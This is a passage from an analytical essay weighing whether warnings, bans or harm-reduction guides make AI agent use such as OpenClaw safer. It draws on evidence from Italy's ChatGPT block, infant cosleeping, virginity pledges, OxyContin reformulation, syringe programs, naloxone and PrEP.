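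The closest precedent for AI is in Italy, where the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from April 1, 2023 until late April. Users could get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country, or with Tor, a network that hides where a user is.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared Italy with other EU countries to estimate what would have happened without the block. On the first working day of the block, Italian searches about VPNs were 52 points higher than expected on Google's 0-to-100 index. The increase faded over the next three days, perhaps because people had found what they needed. The number of people using Tor "bridges", hidden entry points that are harder to block, was about 9 percent higher that week, while the number using ordinary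 Tor connections hardly changed.

*Beyond Code* (2025) also found that searches for VPNs rose in Italy during the block and fell back once it ended. This is good evidence that some people tried to evade the block, but neither study could measure how many ChatGPT users switched to VPNs.

Some Italians do seem to have lost access. Kreitmeir and Raschky examined the public GitHub activity of more than 36,000 programmers in Italy and three other countries. After the block, experienced Italian programmers resolved slightly fewer reported problems, while less experienced ones produced somewhat more. These changes would not be expected if everyone had evaded the block immediately. An early version of the research, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported that software releases by Italian programmers with a listed employer or organization fell by about half for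 two days. The later version used a larger sample and different measures and found no significant effect on overall output, so the early figure probably deserves little weight.

Evasion also depends on how much people want what is banned. The first version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's paper cites an experiment in which researchers gave randomly chosen Chinese internet users a tool for getting around censorship. Access alone did not increase their demand for uncensored information. They read more of it only when the researchers also encouraged them to. Similarly, many people may accept a ban on an agent they were only mildly curious about, while those who rely on the agent may look for a way around the ban.

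Employers can enforce bans more easily than governments can. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many organizations prohibit VPNs and Tor on their own devices and networks, so people in Italy probably evaded the ban mostly at home. Security software can also detect OpenClaw on company computers.

Many employees break workplace rules on AI. In 2025, Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the consultancy KPMG, published a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Almost half of the employees surveyed admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, such as putting sensitive company information into public tools.

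This shows that a written policy is not enough, but it does not show that bans fail. Such a survey cannot distinguish an employee who gave up AI because of a rule from one who never wanted to use it. Many of the violations also involved misusing a tool that the employer had not banned. Most of the tools were chatbots, which need only a browser, whereas an agent such as OpenClaw leaves more traces on a computer.

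### OpenClaw after the warnings

OpenClaw spread quickly despite warnings about it. The project claimed to have more than three million users by April 2026, after the Dutch warning in February and the Chinese restrictions in March.

That figure comes from the project itself, and it can't show how fast OpenClaw would have grown without the warnings. It might have gained more users, or the warnings may have introduced it to some people who had never heard of it. A better test would compare installations in places that issued warnings with those in similar places that did not, or track installations weekly before and after each announcement.

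### How effective would a warning need to be?

Evidence from other fields can at least give a sense of scale. Suppose that 750 people would use an agent if nobody advised them, and that a guide doesn't change this number. As in the earlier example, users lose an average of $86 each if they have seen only a warning and $58 if they have read the guide. Total losses with the guide are then $43,500. To keep losses that low, a warning would have to deter about a third of the 750 people.

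| If the warning or ban worked as well as ... | Reduction in users | Users left | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| D.A.R.E. or the antidrug ads | About 0% | 750 | $64,500 |
| The abstinence course tested by Jemmott and colleagues | 31% | 518 | $44,500 |
| Prohibition in its later years | 30–40% | 450–525 | $38,700–$45,200 |
| Chrome's redesigned warning | 62% | 285 | $24,500 |

The comparison is rough, because declining to visit one website is very different from giving up alcohol. It also assumes that people who ignore a ban take the same precautions as people who ignore a warning. The section "Do those who ignore a ban end up less safe?" examines that assumption. But the comparison suggests that a warning needs to be about as effective as the best abstinence course just to match a reasonably good guide. A general announcement that people should avoid agents seems unlikely to be that effective,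 but a well-designed warning inside a product might be.

### When people listen

People are more likely to obey a rule that someone can enforce, as employers can on computers they own. Governments have more difficulty enforcing rules on OpenClaw than Italy had with ChatGPT, which one company ran as a central service. A government could pressure the companies whose models OpenClaw uses, but some users could then switch to models that run on their own computers.

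Warnings also work better when people lose little by obeying them. Someone who leaves a phishing site, for instance, can usually find the real one. A warning about agents could suggest a substitute, such as pasting an email into a chatbot and sending the reply by hand. People would still get much of the help without letting a program act in their account. This will suit someone who answers five emails a day better than someone who answers two hundred.

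Finally, people have to believe the warning. Most users obeyed browsers' malware warnings, which are almost always correct. They more often dismissed warnings about insecure connections, which are often false alarms caused by badly configured websites. Even Chrome's malware warning was less effective in some weeks than in others. Akhawe and Felt think this may be because it sometimes appeared on well-known sites that had accidentally loaded a dangerous advertisement, and users trusted the site more than the warning.

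Most sessions with an AI agent end without an accident, so someone who has used one safely for months may dismiss "never use an agent" as a false alarm. A narrower warning, such as one against letting an agent that reads strangers' emails send messages without approval, would discourage fewer harmless uses and might be easier to believe.

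## Do those who ignore a ban end up less safe?

A ban can leave people who ignore it worse off than if it had never existed. They may go ahead without learning which precautions matter, or switch to something more dangerous. This doesn't always happen. For example, Italians who got around the block on ChatGPT were still using the same product.

People who ignore a ban may take fewer precautions than other users, but that alone doesn't show that the ban made them careless. Suppose 100 people want to use an agent, and 60 would set it up carefully and 40 carelessly. A warning puts off 40 of the careful people and 10 of the careless ones, which leaves 20 careful users and 30 careless ones. The share of careless users has risen from 40 to 60 percent, although their number has fallen and nobody has changed how they set up an agent. Researchers call this a selection effect, because the warning has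 changed who remains in the group.

To show that a ban makes people less safe, researchers have to compare how the same people, or very similar ones, behave with and without it.

### Babies, beds and sofas

The closest parallel to a flat warning about agents is advice never to share a bed with a baby. The advice is mainly meant to prevent suffocation and sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), a baby's death that remains unexplained after investigation. But young babies need feeding several times a night, and critics worry that exhausted parents trying to follow the advice will feed the baby on a sofa and fall asleep there, which is much more dangerous than sharing a bed.

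*Hazardous cosleeping environments and risk factors amenable to change* (Blair, Sidebotham and colleagues, 2009) examined 80 SIDS deaths in south-west England between 2003 and 2006. The researchers compared the bereaved families with 87 randomly chosen families and with 82 families at high risk of SIDS, which typically had young, poor mothers who smoked. Of the 79 babies who died during sleep, 13 had been sharing a sofa. One baby in the random group and none in the high-risk group had slept that way on the day or night the researchers asked about.

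Most of these families had not planned to use the sofa. It was the usual sleeping place for only one of the 13 babies, and in seven cases a parent had been feeding the baby and fell asleep by accident. Two families said that someone had advised them against bringing the baby into bed, but that they had not realized how dangerous a sofa was.

Those two families are the most direct evidence that the advice caused harm, but Blair and colleagues call it anecdotal. The timing of sofa deaths also fits the theory. After a study in the mid-1990s, British advice told parents to avoid sleeping with their babies, particularly if they smoked. Over the next decade, estimated sofa deaths in England and Wales rose from 24 to 42 a year, even though the overall SIDS rate halved. However, other habits changed over the same years, and there was no comparison group of parents who didn't receive the advice.

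The danger of sofas is much better established. In *Bed-Sharing in the Absence of Hazardous Circumstances*, Blair, Sidebotham and colleagues (2014) combined the two English studies to compare 400 babies who died with 1,386 living babies.

| Where the baby slept | Babies who died | Comparison babies | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not with an adult | 255 | 1,173 | 1.0 |
| On a sofa or chair with an adult | 33 | 7 | 18.3 |
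| In bed next to an adult who had drunk more than two units of alcohol | 29 | 12 | 18.3 |
| In bed next to an adult who smoked | 59 | 63 | 4.0 |
| In bed with none of these hazards | 24 | 131 | 1.1 |

For a rare event such as SIDS, an odds ratio is roughly the risk divided by the risk in the first row. The researchers adjusted these ratios for other differences between the families, such as premature birth and the mother's education. The ratio of 1.1 for bed-sharing without hazards is too close to 1 to show any added risk.

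### How many parents would have to move?

These results allow a rough estimate of when advice against bed-sharing would do more harm than good. The first row includes babies who slept in a separate room, which is riskier than a cot in the parents' room. When the researchers took separate rooms into account, the odds ratio was 28.8 for sofas and 1.6 for bed-sharing without hazards, though the 1.6 could still be due to chance.

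Suppose the advice persuades a group of parents to stop sharing a bed. If a share p of them end up on a sofa and the others use a cot in their own room, the average risk for their babies is:

(1 − p) × 1 + p × 28.8 = 1 + 27.8p

This is higher than 1.6 if p is more than about 0.02, so the advice would do more harm than good if just over 2 in 100 of these families moved to a sofa. For parents who smoke, the risk in bed is 6.2, so the same advice would still help unless about 19 in 100 moved.

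The sofa figure is probably too high for this purpose, because it includes parents who had been drinking or who smoked. Seven of the 13 sofa deaths in the 2009 study involved alcohol or drugs. A sober parent on a sofa presumably poses less danger, which would raise both thresholds.

When the gap in losses between the safer and riskier options is smaller, more users can switch to the riskier one before a ban increases total losses. In the earlier invented example, users lose $30 a year with an isolated agent and $100 with an unprotected one. A company that blocked the isolated agent would increase total losses only if more than 30 percent of its users switched to the unprotected one. If losses with the unprotected agent were seven times as high, rather than roughly three times, the threshold would fall to about 14 percent.

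### American and British advice

The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) is stricter. Its current policy, *Sleep-Related Infant Deaths* (Moon, Carlin and Hand, 2022), says that it cannot recommend bed-sharing "under any circumstances". The AAP's *Safe Sleep* estimates that sharing a sleeping surface raises the risk five to ten times for babies under four months old. Blair and colleagues' estimate for babies under about three months was only 1.6 times, which again could be due to chance. This disagreement matters more to the choice of advice than the danger of sofas, which both sides accept. The AAP puts the risk on a sofa or soft armchair at up to 67 times higher.

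Even so, the AAP qualifies its warning against bed-sharing. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that parents sometimes fall asleep while feeding a baby, and explain that an adult bed is then less hazardous than a sofa. They also list the circumstances that make bed-sharing most dangerous.

British guidance goes further. The quality standard from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which sets standards for the health service, is that midwives and health visitors should explain safer bed-sharing at each routine appointment after a birth. The advice includes using a firm, flat mattress, laying the baby face up, keeping pillows and duvets away, and never sleeping on a sofa or chair with the baby, according to a 2021 guideline quoted by NCMD, England's child mortality database.

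It is hard to tell from national death rates which approach works better, because British and American families differ in many other ways and the two countries classify some deaths differently. Moon and colleagues note that there are no randomized trials on sleep-related infant deaths.

Surveys show that sleeping on a sofa with a baby is common, but they rarely show why parents do it. *Infant Care Practices, Caregiver Awareness of Safe Sleep Advice*, a review of research on parents' habits, cites a British study in which 12 percent of White British mothers had shared a sofa with their baby once and another 20 percent more than once. Another study found that 16 percent of White British mothers had fallen asleep with their baby on a sofa, compared with 4 percent of Pakistani mothers.

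*Beyond the rules* (Grubb, Young and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 60 studies of parents and found that some had slept on chairs or sofas to avoid sharing a bed. About half the studies relied on interviews or focus groups, which cannot show how often this happens. The review also found that parents frequently hide bed-sharing from health professionals. A nurse who doesn't know that a baby sleeps in the parents' bed has less reason to ask whether anyone in it smokes or drinks.

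Better advice has not ended sofa deaths. By 2014, UNICEF UK had a leaflet explaining that a sofa is not a safe alternative to a bed. Pease, Turner and colleagues (2023), in *Changes in background characteristics and risk factors among SIDS infants in England*, found that 15 of 132 babies who died in 2020 (11.4 percent) had been sharing a sofa or chair. The figure in the two earlier studies was 8.4 percent, and the difference could be due to chance. Where investigators recorded the family's routine, about half of the deaths followed a disruption such as a holiday or overnight guests. Parents can evidently end up on a sofa because they are tired or away from home, whatever they have been told about beds.

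### Virginity pledges

A flat warning could also make people less safe by leaving them unprepared. Research on virginity pledges, in which teenagers promise not to have sex before marriage, offers some evidence of this.

Janet Rosenbaum used a national survey to compare 289 American teenagers who later took a pledge with 645 who did not. None of them had had sex or taken a pledge when the survey began. Pledgers tend to be more religious than other teenagers, so Rosenbaum matched the two groups on more than 100 characteristics measured before the pledge, including their attitudes to sex and birth control.

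Five years later, the two groups were about equally likely to have had premarital sex and had started at similar ages. But the share who said they had used condoms in the previous year was ten percentage points lower among pledgers, according to DentistryIQ's *Teens who pledge virginity*. Pledgers were also less likely to use any form of birth control. By then, 82 percent of them denied ever having taken a pledge.

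In terms of the formula for agents, the pledge left the share of users (u) about the same but lowered the share who took precautions (s), which is what critics of flat warnings fear. It is less clear that this did harm, because the two groups had similar rates of sexually transmitted disease.

A later study by the sociologist Anthony Paik and colleagues did find worse outcomes for those who broke abstinence pledges. Mic's *Abstinence-Only Sex Ed Just Doesn't Work, Says Yet Another Study* reports that, among sexually active young women, 30 percent of pledge breakers became pregnant outside marriage within six years, compared with 18 percent of those who had never pledged. Paik and colleagues also found that pledge breakers had a higher risk of HPV, a sexually transmitted virus, after allowing for differences in their exposure to it.

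Paik's explanation is that many pledgers probably received abstinence-only education, which did not teach them about contraception. If so, the harm came from missing information rather than the promise to wait. A teenager could take a pledge and still learn how to use a condom, just as an adviser can discourage people from using agents and still explain how to isolate one.

Selection could explain some of these results. Rosenbaum's matching removes differences that the survey measured, but pledgers may still differ from non-pledgers in ways the survey missed, such as how comfortable they are buying condoms. Paik's comparison leaves out everyone who kept their pledge, so it cannot show whether pledging increased pregnancies overall.

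*Adolescent Virginity Pledges, Condom Use, and Sexually Transmitted Diseases Among Young Adults*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, reaches the opposite conclusion. It found that pledgers were about 25 percent less likely to have a sexually transmitted disease as young adults, and that pledging predicted lower disease rates better than condom use did. But people who choose to pledge may have been at lower risk to begin with. Rosenbaum handled this problem better through closer matching and found no difference in disease.

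The randomized evaluation of four abstinence programs avoids the selection problem, and it found no change in either abstinence or unprotected sex. This doesn't refute Rosenbaum, because taking a class is different from making a promise. But it suggests that advice to abstain doesn't necessarily make people careless.

### OxyContin and heroin

By 2010, many Americans were misusing OxyContin, a prescription opioid painkiller, by crushing the pills to get the whole dose at once. That year the manufacturer replaced them with a version much harder to crush or dissolve. People who depended on the drug could stop, find another way to take it, or switch to another opioid. Heroin was cheap and available in many places, but its strength varied and users could not reliably tell what they were taking.

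Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states to test whether the new pill pushed people to heroin. Heroin deaths rose most where OxyContin misuse had been most common, as they would if people had switched. An earlier version of the paper reports that these increases began immediately after the change, and finds less evidence that opioid deaths overall fell more in those states.

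William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power reached a similar conclusion in 2019. They estimated that for every death from other opioids that the new pill prevented, there was one more from heroin, so the combined death rate did not fall.

Selection among individuals is much less of a problem here, because the new pill replaced the old one everywhere at once. The states with the most misuse could still have differed in other ways, such as how easily heroin dealers could reach them. But such a difference would also have to explain why heroin deaths began to rise so soon after the change.

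The damage may have grown over time. *The Evolving Consequences of Oxycontin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (Powell and Pacula, 2020) found that the reformulation led illegal drug markets to grow and evolve. But Alpert told the American Economic Association that the new pill might prevent some people from starting to misuse opioids, which could bring benefits later. The same policy can therefore harm existing users and protect potential ones.

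This is the strongest evidence that taking away one option can push people to a worse one. But the policy introduced a safer product, rather than a warning or a ban on the drug. Critics of both warnings and guides favor this kind of change. A developer who makes an agent safer but much more annoying could similarly drive users to one with fewer protections.

The effect is likely to be smaller for agents, because people who stop using one do not go through withdrawal. Many could return to a chatbot or do the task by hand. The people most likely to switch are probably those whose work depends on an agent, especially if they can install a replacement in a few minutes.

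### Forced password changes

Some rules make people less safe than intended even when everyone follows them. For years, many employers required staff to choose a new password every few months, so that a stolen one would soon stop working. But people who must keep inventing passwords tend to change the old one only slightly, for example from "Autumn1" to "Autumn2".

In 2010, the computer scientists Yinqian Zhang, Fabian Monrose and Michael Reiter measured how predictable these changes were. They obtained old passwords from more than 7,700 accounts at a university that required a change every three months, and wrote a program that guessed each new password from an earlier one. An attacker who has stolen a file of scrambled passwords can make guesses without the website blocking them. Under those conditions, the program could find 41 percent of the new passwords in about three seconds each.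 For 17 percent of accounts, it needed fewer than five guesses, few enough to try on an ordinary login page.

Selection cannot explain this result, since everyone at the university had to follow the rule. But the study doesn't show that the rule made accounts less safe than they would have been without it. Without a forced change, someone who had stolen a password could have kept using it. The rule could still do harm overall if people chose weaker passwords from the start because they knew they would soon have to replace them.

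The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose standards many companies follow, advised against routine password changes in 2017. Its 2025 guidelines prohibit organizations that follow them from requiring such changes, but these organizations must still force a change when there is evidence that someone has stolen the password.

People could also follow a rule about agents without getting all the protection it was meant to provide. For example, an employer might require staff to run agents on a separate computer. An employee could obey by buying a cheap laptop and signing in to all the same accounts. That would protect the files on the main computer but not the email.

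### How people set up their own agents

Plenty of evidence shows that people set up agents unsafely. The easiest problem to count is a control page that anyone on the internet can reach, because researchers can scan for it. Censys and Maor Dayan each counted tens of thousands of exposed OpenClaw installations.

A reachable page may still ask for a password. Jamieson O'Reilly showed that if the login is missing or misconfigured, an intruder could read the owner's passwords and messages and send messages in the owner's name. Krebs on Security adds that the intruder could hide or change messages before the owner saw them, so the owner might not notice anything wrong.

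Attackers look for weaknesses like these. Krebs on Security describes a hacker with limited skills who used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network security devices in at least 55 countries within five weeks. The hacker looked for exposed management pages and weak passwords with no second login step, and moved on to easier targets when a system was better protected. An agent with an exposed control page and a weak password would be a similar target, although the devices in this case were not agents.

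Internet scans miss most other unsafe setups. A laptop behind a home router usually does not appear in them, even if its agent can read every file and send email without asking. Scans also cannot detect an agent's approval settings. OpenClaw ran commands without approval prompts by default, so users did not have to switch them off.

Agent use on personal accounts and devices is also hard to observe. Bitdefender found employees connecting work email and internal systems to their own agents, but it could detect this only because it had software on the companies' computers. For agents at home, the evidence is mostly specialists' judgment. James Wilson told Krebs on Security that he would not be comfortable running one without precautions such as a virtual machine, an isolated network and strict firewall rules, and that far too many OpenClaw users had taken none.

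This evidence shows that unsafe setups exist and that some are common, but not that warnings or bans caused them. Censys had already counted more than 21,000 exposed installations by the end of January, before the Dutch warning in February and the Chinese restrictions in March. Early versions of OpenClaw also accepted connections from any network by default, which would explain much of the exposure even without any warnings.

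The counts also lack a comparison group. Employees who use agents without permission may well have worse setups than those who use approved ones, but they may also be more impatient or more confident, and might have been careless with an approved agent too. Jason Clinton's claim that refusals lead to agents a company cannot see or switch off is plausible, but we can't tell from a count of hidden agents how many would have been safer if the company had approved them.

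### How to test it

A company that receives more requests to use agents than it can review at once could test the effect of a refusal or a long delay by reviewing the requests in random order. After two months, it would compare how agents were used by employees whose requests it had approved and by those still waiting. The two groups should be similar at the start, so a large difference would probably be due to the approval.

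This would be difficult to measure, because employees who are breaking a rule have a reason to hide it. An outside researcher could give both groups a small program to run on their work and personal computers. The program would record whether an agent was isolated, which types of accounts it could reach, whether it asked for approval and whether strangers could reach its control page. The employer would see only the totals. Some people would still decline to run the program, and if more of them were in the waiting group, refusals would look safer than they are.

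A bank or consumer group could test a flat warning against a guide in the same way, by sending each to randomly chosen customers who had expressed interest in agents. It would need to count unsafe setups among everyone who received each message, including those who never installed an agent. If it looked only at users, the selection effect would bias the comparison again.

Such a study could be fairly small. In the earlier worked example, 48 percent of tempted people ran an unprotected agent after the warning, compared with 30 percent after the guide. If the real difference were that big, a study with about 110 people in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The rare disasters that unsafe settings can lead to would be much harder to study than the settings themselves.

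Researchers could also compare the weekly number of exposed OpenClaw pages without a password in the Netherlands and in neighboring countries, before and after the Dutch warning. This would be weaker evidence, because a Dutch user may rent a server in Germany and because software updates were fixing some unsafe defaults at the same time.

Even a randomized study could miss part of the effect if it only compared totals. A warning might lead 100 careless people to give up agents and 20 careful ones to switch to a less safe setup. The number of unsafe setups would then fall, even though the warning had harmed those 20. Researchers could look for such people by asking everyone beforehand which agent they planned to use and how they would set it up, then checking what they did.

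## Does safer-use advice increase use or carelessness?

The main objection to harm reduction is that it can defeat its own purpose. People who would have stayed away may start because the activity now looks safe, and people who already do it may take more risks because they feel better protected. The second reaction is called risk compensation.

The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea famous in 1975, when he argued that American car safety rules had failed to reduce road deaths because better-protected drivers drove more dangerously and killed more pedestrians. But Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found in 2003 that seat belt laws saved lives, and they saw no sign that drivers became more reckless once they wore belts.

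A precaution can have a large net benefit even if it leads people to take somewhat more risks (risk compensation). Suppose it reduces the expected loss from each risky act by a share r. The benefit disappears only if people then take the risk at least 1 / (1 − r) times as often as before.

| Share of the loss removed | Increase in use that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 25% |
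| 50% | 100% |
| 70% | 233% |
| 90% | 900% |

In the worked example, isolation removed 70 percent of an agent owner's losses. The owner would have to give the agent more than three times as much risky work to end up worse off than before. If a precaution removed only 10 percent of losses, about 11 percent more risky work would cancel the benefit.

This calculation covers only the losses that the precaution reduces. Any extra use increases the dangers that the precaution doesn't address.

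### Clean needles and infections

County Health Rankings' *Syringe services programs*, an American guide to public health research, finds strong evidence that syringe programs reduce HIV infections and needle sharing. It also finds weaker evidence that they may reduce injecting and bring more people into treatment.

The results for hepatitis C, another virus that spreads through shared needles, are less clear. Platt, Minozzi and colleagues reviewed 28 studies from North America, Europe, Australia and China in *Needle syringe programmes and opioid substitution therapy for preventing hepatitis C transmission* (2017). They looked separately at clean needles and at substitution therapy, in which people take a prescribed opioid such as methadone by mouth and so inject less.

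| Service | Change in the risk of catching hepatitis C | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution therapy | −50% | −60% to −37% |
| Good access to clean needles | −21% | −61% to +61% |
| Both | −74% | −93% to −11% |

The interval for needles alone is wide enough to include both a large benefit and a large harm. The average also obscures a difference between continents. *HIV control programs reduce HIV incidence but not HCV incidence*, a study of people who inject drugs in Hai Phong, Vietnam, quotes figures linking good access to needles with a 76 percent lower risk in Europe and a 25 percent higher risk in North America, though the North American increase could easily be due to chance.

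One possible explanation is that European and North American studies measured different things. LSHTM's *Global review quantifies impacts of progress in reducing hepatitis C risks* explains that European studies tended to count people who used a new syringe for every injection, while North American studies often counted how regularly people visited a program. Someone can visit every week and still share needles. The most frequent visitors may also inject the most, so they could have a higher risk whatever the program does.

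The weaker results are also partly due to how infectious hepatitis C is. A syringe contaminated with hepatitis C is 5 to 20 times more infectious than one contaminated with HIV, according to the Hai Phong study, so using clean needles most of the time may be enough to slow HIV but not hepatitis C. Partial precautions against prompt injection may also not be enough.

None of the 28 studies assigned people to services at random, and Platt and colleagues judged most of them to have a serious or critical risk of bias. A randomized trial would be much easier to run for a guide to AI agents, because a trial of needle services would have to withhold clean needles from some people at risk of a deadly infection.

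### Packham's finding on overdoses

Most earlier research found no link between syringe programs and increased drug use. But that research relied mostly on small samples and self-reports, and much of it was done before fentanyl, an opioid up to 50 times stronger than heroin, became common in the United States.

Packham (2022), in *Syringe Exchange Programs and Harm Reduction*, used official records to compare 79 American counties where a syringe exchange opened between 2009 and 2016 with counties that had none. Her main estimates compare counties in the same state and year, adjusting for differences such as poverty and unemployment.

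HIV diagnoses fell by 15.4 percent after a needle program opened, but deaths involving opioids rose by 21.6 percent. In an average county, that meant about one fewer HIV diagnosis and three more deaths each year. If the programs caused both changes, they did not lower total harm, even though they reduced HIV diagnoses as intended.

Packham suggests three ways a program might lead people to inject more. Free supplies make injecting cheaper. Visitors can meet other users, who may introduce them to new drugs. And a county that opens a program may appear more tolerant of drug use, so people worry less about the police. Clean needles do not make an overdose less likely, so any increase in injecting would lead to more overdoses.

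Several checks support her result. Deaths were not rising unusually fast in these counties before the programs opened. She estimated an increase in opioid deaths in all 105 versions of her analysis, and the increase was statistically significant at the 5 percent level in 76 of them. Drug arrests also rose, while deaths from traffic accidents and alcohol did not change significantly.

The biggest problem is separating the effect of the programs from that of fentanyl. Packham finds that the increase in deaths comes from counties where programs opened between 2013 and 2016, after fentanyl arrived. She takes this to mean that needle programs are more dangerous when the drug supply is more dangerous. But fentanyl could have reached these counties at about the same time as the programs for unrelated reasons. Comparing counties within a state does not fully solve this, because fentanyl could spread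 through one county before the next. The absence of an earlier trend does not rule it out either, since a sudden change in the drug supply would not necessarily show up in earlier data.

McKenna criticizes Packham on similar grounds in *Study claiming SSPs increase overdoses overlooks nuances of real world drug environments*, a reply written for the R Street Institute, a think tank that supports harm reduction.

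Another possibility is that local officials opened programs because they could see a drug problem getting worse. Packham found that poverty, unemployment and a county's racial makeup did not predict where programs opened, but officials may have been reacting to information not included in these figures, such as reports from emergency rooms.

Packham's study is therefore a serious warning but not proof. It deserves more weight than surveys in which drug users report their own behavior, because it uses official death records, which do not depend on honest answers. She found that HIV fell most in cities and deaths rose most in rural counties, where treatment is harder to find. At one rural program in Ohio, only 1 percent of clients accepted a referral to treatment.

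Two of her three mechanisms could apply to a guide to AI agents. A guide makes agents easier to set up, and readers may take one from a public authority as approval. The third applies less, because agent owners can already meet online.

### Naloxone

Naloxone reverses an opioid overdose if someone gives it in time. Many programs hand it out to drug users and their families and teach them to recognize an overdose. Critics worry that drug users will take larger or more frequent doses if they expect a friend to revive them.

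The best-known evidence in favor is a 2013 Massachusetts study by Alexander Walley and colleagues, which compared communities with different amounts of training. Overdose death rates were 27 percent lower in communities that had trained up to 100 people per 100,000 residents than in communities that had trained nobody. They were 46 percent lower where programs had trained more than 100, according to the 2025 review *Effectiveness of naloxone distribution in community settings to reduce opioid overdose deaths*. The larger difference with more training makes coincidence less likely, although communities that organize a lot of training may also do other things to prevent deaths.

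Simple before-and-after comparisons are weaker evidence. In the county that includes Chicago, annual overdose deaths more than doubled in the four years before a naloxone program began in 2001, then fell by 30 percent in the next three years. Deaths might have fallen from that peak without the program. *Evaluation of a large-scale health department naloxone distribution program* (2023) reports that deaths in Hamilton County, Ohio, fell from 679 in the two years before a naloxone program started to 609 in the two years after. But the typical monthly number did not change significantly.

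Jennifer Doleac and Anita Mukherjee reached a much less favorable conclusion in a 2018 working paper, which compared American states before and after each passed a law making naloxone easier to get. Afterward, emergency rooms treated more opioid cases and police recorded more opioid-related thefts, but opioid deaths did not fall overall. In the Midwest, they rose by 14 percent.

Doleac and Mukherjee pointed out that naloxone could increase drug use in two ways. It might encourage riskier use, or keep people alive who then go on using drugs. Only the first is risk compensation, and keeping people alive is a success even if they later appear in emergency room statistics. Emergency visits may also rise because trained bystanders call an ambulance when they would previously have been too late or too frightened. The increase in visits is therefore weak evidence that people became more reckless.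 The lack of a fall in deaths is harder to explain without riskier use.

The health policy researchers Richard Frank, Keith Humphreys and Harold Pollack replied that a law is a poor measure of how much naloxone people have. A state can change its rules without many drug users getting naloxone, whereas Walley counted people who had been trained. They also objected that fentanyl was spreading through the Midwest in the same years.

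Other studies of naloxone laws found better results. Daniel Rees and colleagues estimated that the laws reduced opioid deaths by about a tenth. In 2019, Rahi Abouk, Rosalie Pacula and David Powell found that deaths fell by about a quarter or more in the years after states let pharmacists supply naloxone on their own authority, but that weaker laws had no clear effect.

This makes it unlikely that risk compensation generally cancels the benefit of naloxone. It could still reduce the benefit, because a study of total deaths cannot measure how many more lives naloxone would have saved if nobody had changed their behavior.

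Researchers evaluating a guide to AI agents could repeat the mistake of tracking whether a law passed instead of how much was supplied, if they track whether the guide was published instead of how many people read it. If few people read a government's guide, national figures won't show whether it works or makes people careless.

### Sex education and condoms

Comprehensive sex education is closer to safer-use advice for agents because it consists mainly of information. These courses often present abstinence as the safest choice and then explain contraception, much like Kyle Tobener's "try not to do that, but if you do". Critics feared that explaining contraception would undermine the advice to abstain.

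In 2012, Helen Chin and colleagues reviewed 66 studies of comprehensive sex education for a US government panel. Teenagers who took the courses were about 12 percent less likely to be sexually active than those who didn't, had about 25 percent less unprotected sex, and had fewer sexual partners. Most of these figures are self-reported, and some teenagers may have given the answers the course taught them. Still, it would be surprising for so many studies to find less sexual activity if the courses encouraged it.

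Handing out condoms without requiring counseling may increase teenage births. Kasey Buckles and Daniel Hungerman studied American schools that began giving students condoms in the early 1990s, mostly to prevent HIV. They compared counties with and without these programs and found that access to condoms at school increased teenage births by about 10 percent. Programs that did not require counseling accounted for the increase.

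The programs might have led some students to start having sex and others to switch from the pill to condoms, which fail more often in ordinary use. A program can therefore make people less safe without making them careless, by moving them from a stronger precaution to a weaker one. Similarly, someone who gives an agent no access to their email might read that approval prompts make access safe, and then connect the agent.

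The importance of counseling is less certain than the overall result. Schools that required counseling may have differed in other ways, such as having more staff or more involved parents. The programs also ran when fear of AIDS was changing teenagers' habits. Still, the finding fits with the success of comprehensive courses, which explain what each method does and does not prevent.

A ready-made installer that puts an agent in a sandbox might be the equivalent of a condom handed out without explanation. It would help people who could not build a sandbox themselves. But if it came without a warning that a sandboxed agent can still misuse an email account, some of them might connect an account they otherwise would not have connected.

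### Pills that prevent HIV

Since 2012, people at high risk of HIV have been able to take a daily pill, called pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), that prevents infection. The pill does not protect against other sexually transmitted infections, so the rate of those infections among its users can show whether they take more risks.

The PROUD trial in England randomly assigned 544 men who have sex with men to be offered an HIV-prevention pill either immediately or after a year. The men knew whether they were taking it, so the trial could test whether feeling protected led them to take more risks. Three men in the immediate group caught HIV, compared with 20 in the delayed group. Other sexually transmitted infections were about equally common in the two groups.

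A larger 2019 Australian study by Michael Traeger and colleagues suggests some risk compensation. Among 1,378 participants with earlier test records, the rate of other sexually transmitted infections was 41 percent higher after they joined the study. But people on PrEP have frequent checkups, which find infections that would otherwise go unnoticed. After the researchers adjusted for the extra tests, the increase was 12 percent.

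Preventing most HIV infections seems worth a modest rise in treatable infections. Research on agents could make safer-use advice look more harmful than it is, because owners who have read a guide may check their logs and find problems that other owners never notice. They could then report more incidents even if they are safer.

### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

Support for harm reduction has recently weakened in North America. R Street Institute's *Messages Underpinning Backlash to U.S. Harm Reduction Policy* reports that Idaho repealed its authorization of syringe programs in 2024 and that Nebraska's governor vetoed a bill that would have let communities approve them. In 2025, San Francisco began to require programs that hand out supplies to provide counseling or connect people to treatment and other services. This policy still allows harm reduction but attaches a condition, and the evidence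 on school condoms offers some support for doing so.

The US federal government went further in July 2025, when an executive order halted funding for harm reduction services, according to Psychiatric News' *Federal funding cuts to syringe service programs may result in 56000 deaths*. Even before the order, federal money could not pay for needles, as County Health Rankings notes, but it could pay for related services such as needle disposal and HIV testing.

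A June 2026 study from the University of Colorado Anschutz simulated five years of cuts to syringe programs. In its worst case, which is lower than the figure in that headline, 39,600 more people who inject drugs would die, 15,600 of them from overdoses. Packham's results suggest the opposite, since she found more overdose deaths where programs opened. The simulation cannot settle the disagreement because its results depend on what its designers assumed the programs do. Real closures could provide better evidence. If Packham is right, overdose deaths should fall in counties that lose a program, compared with similar counties that keep one.

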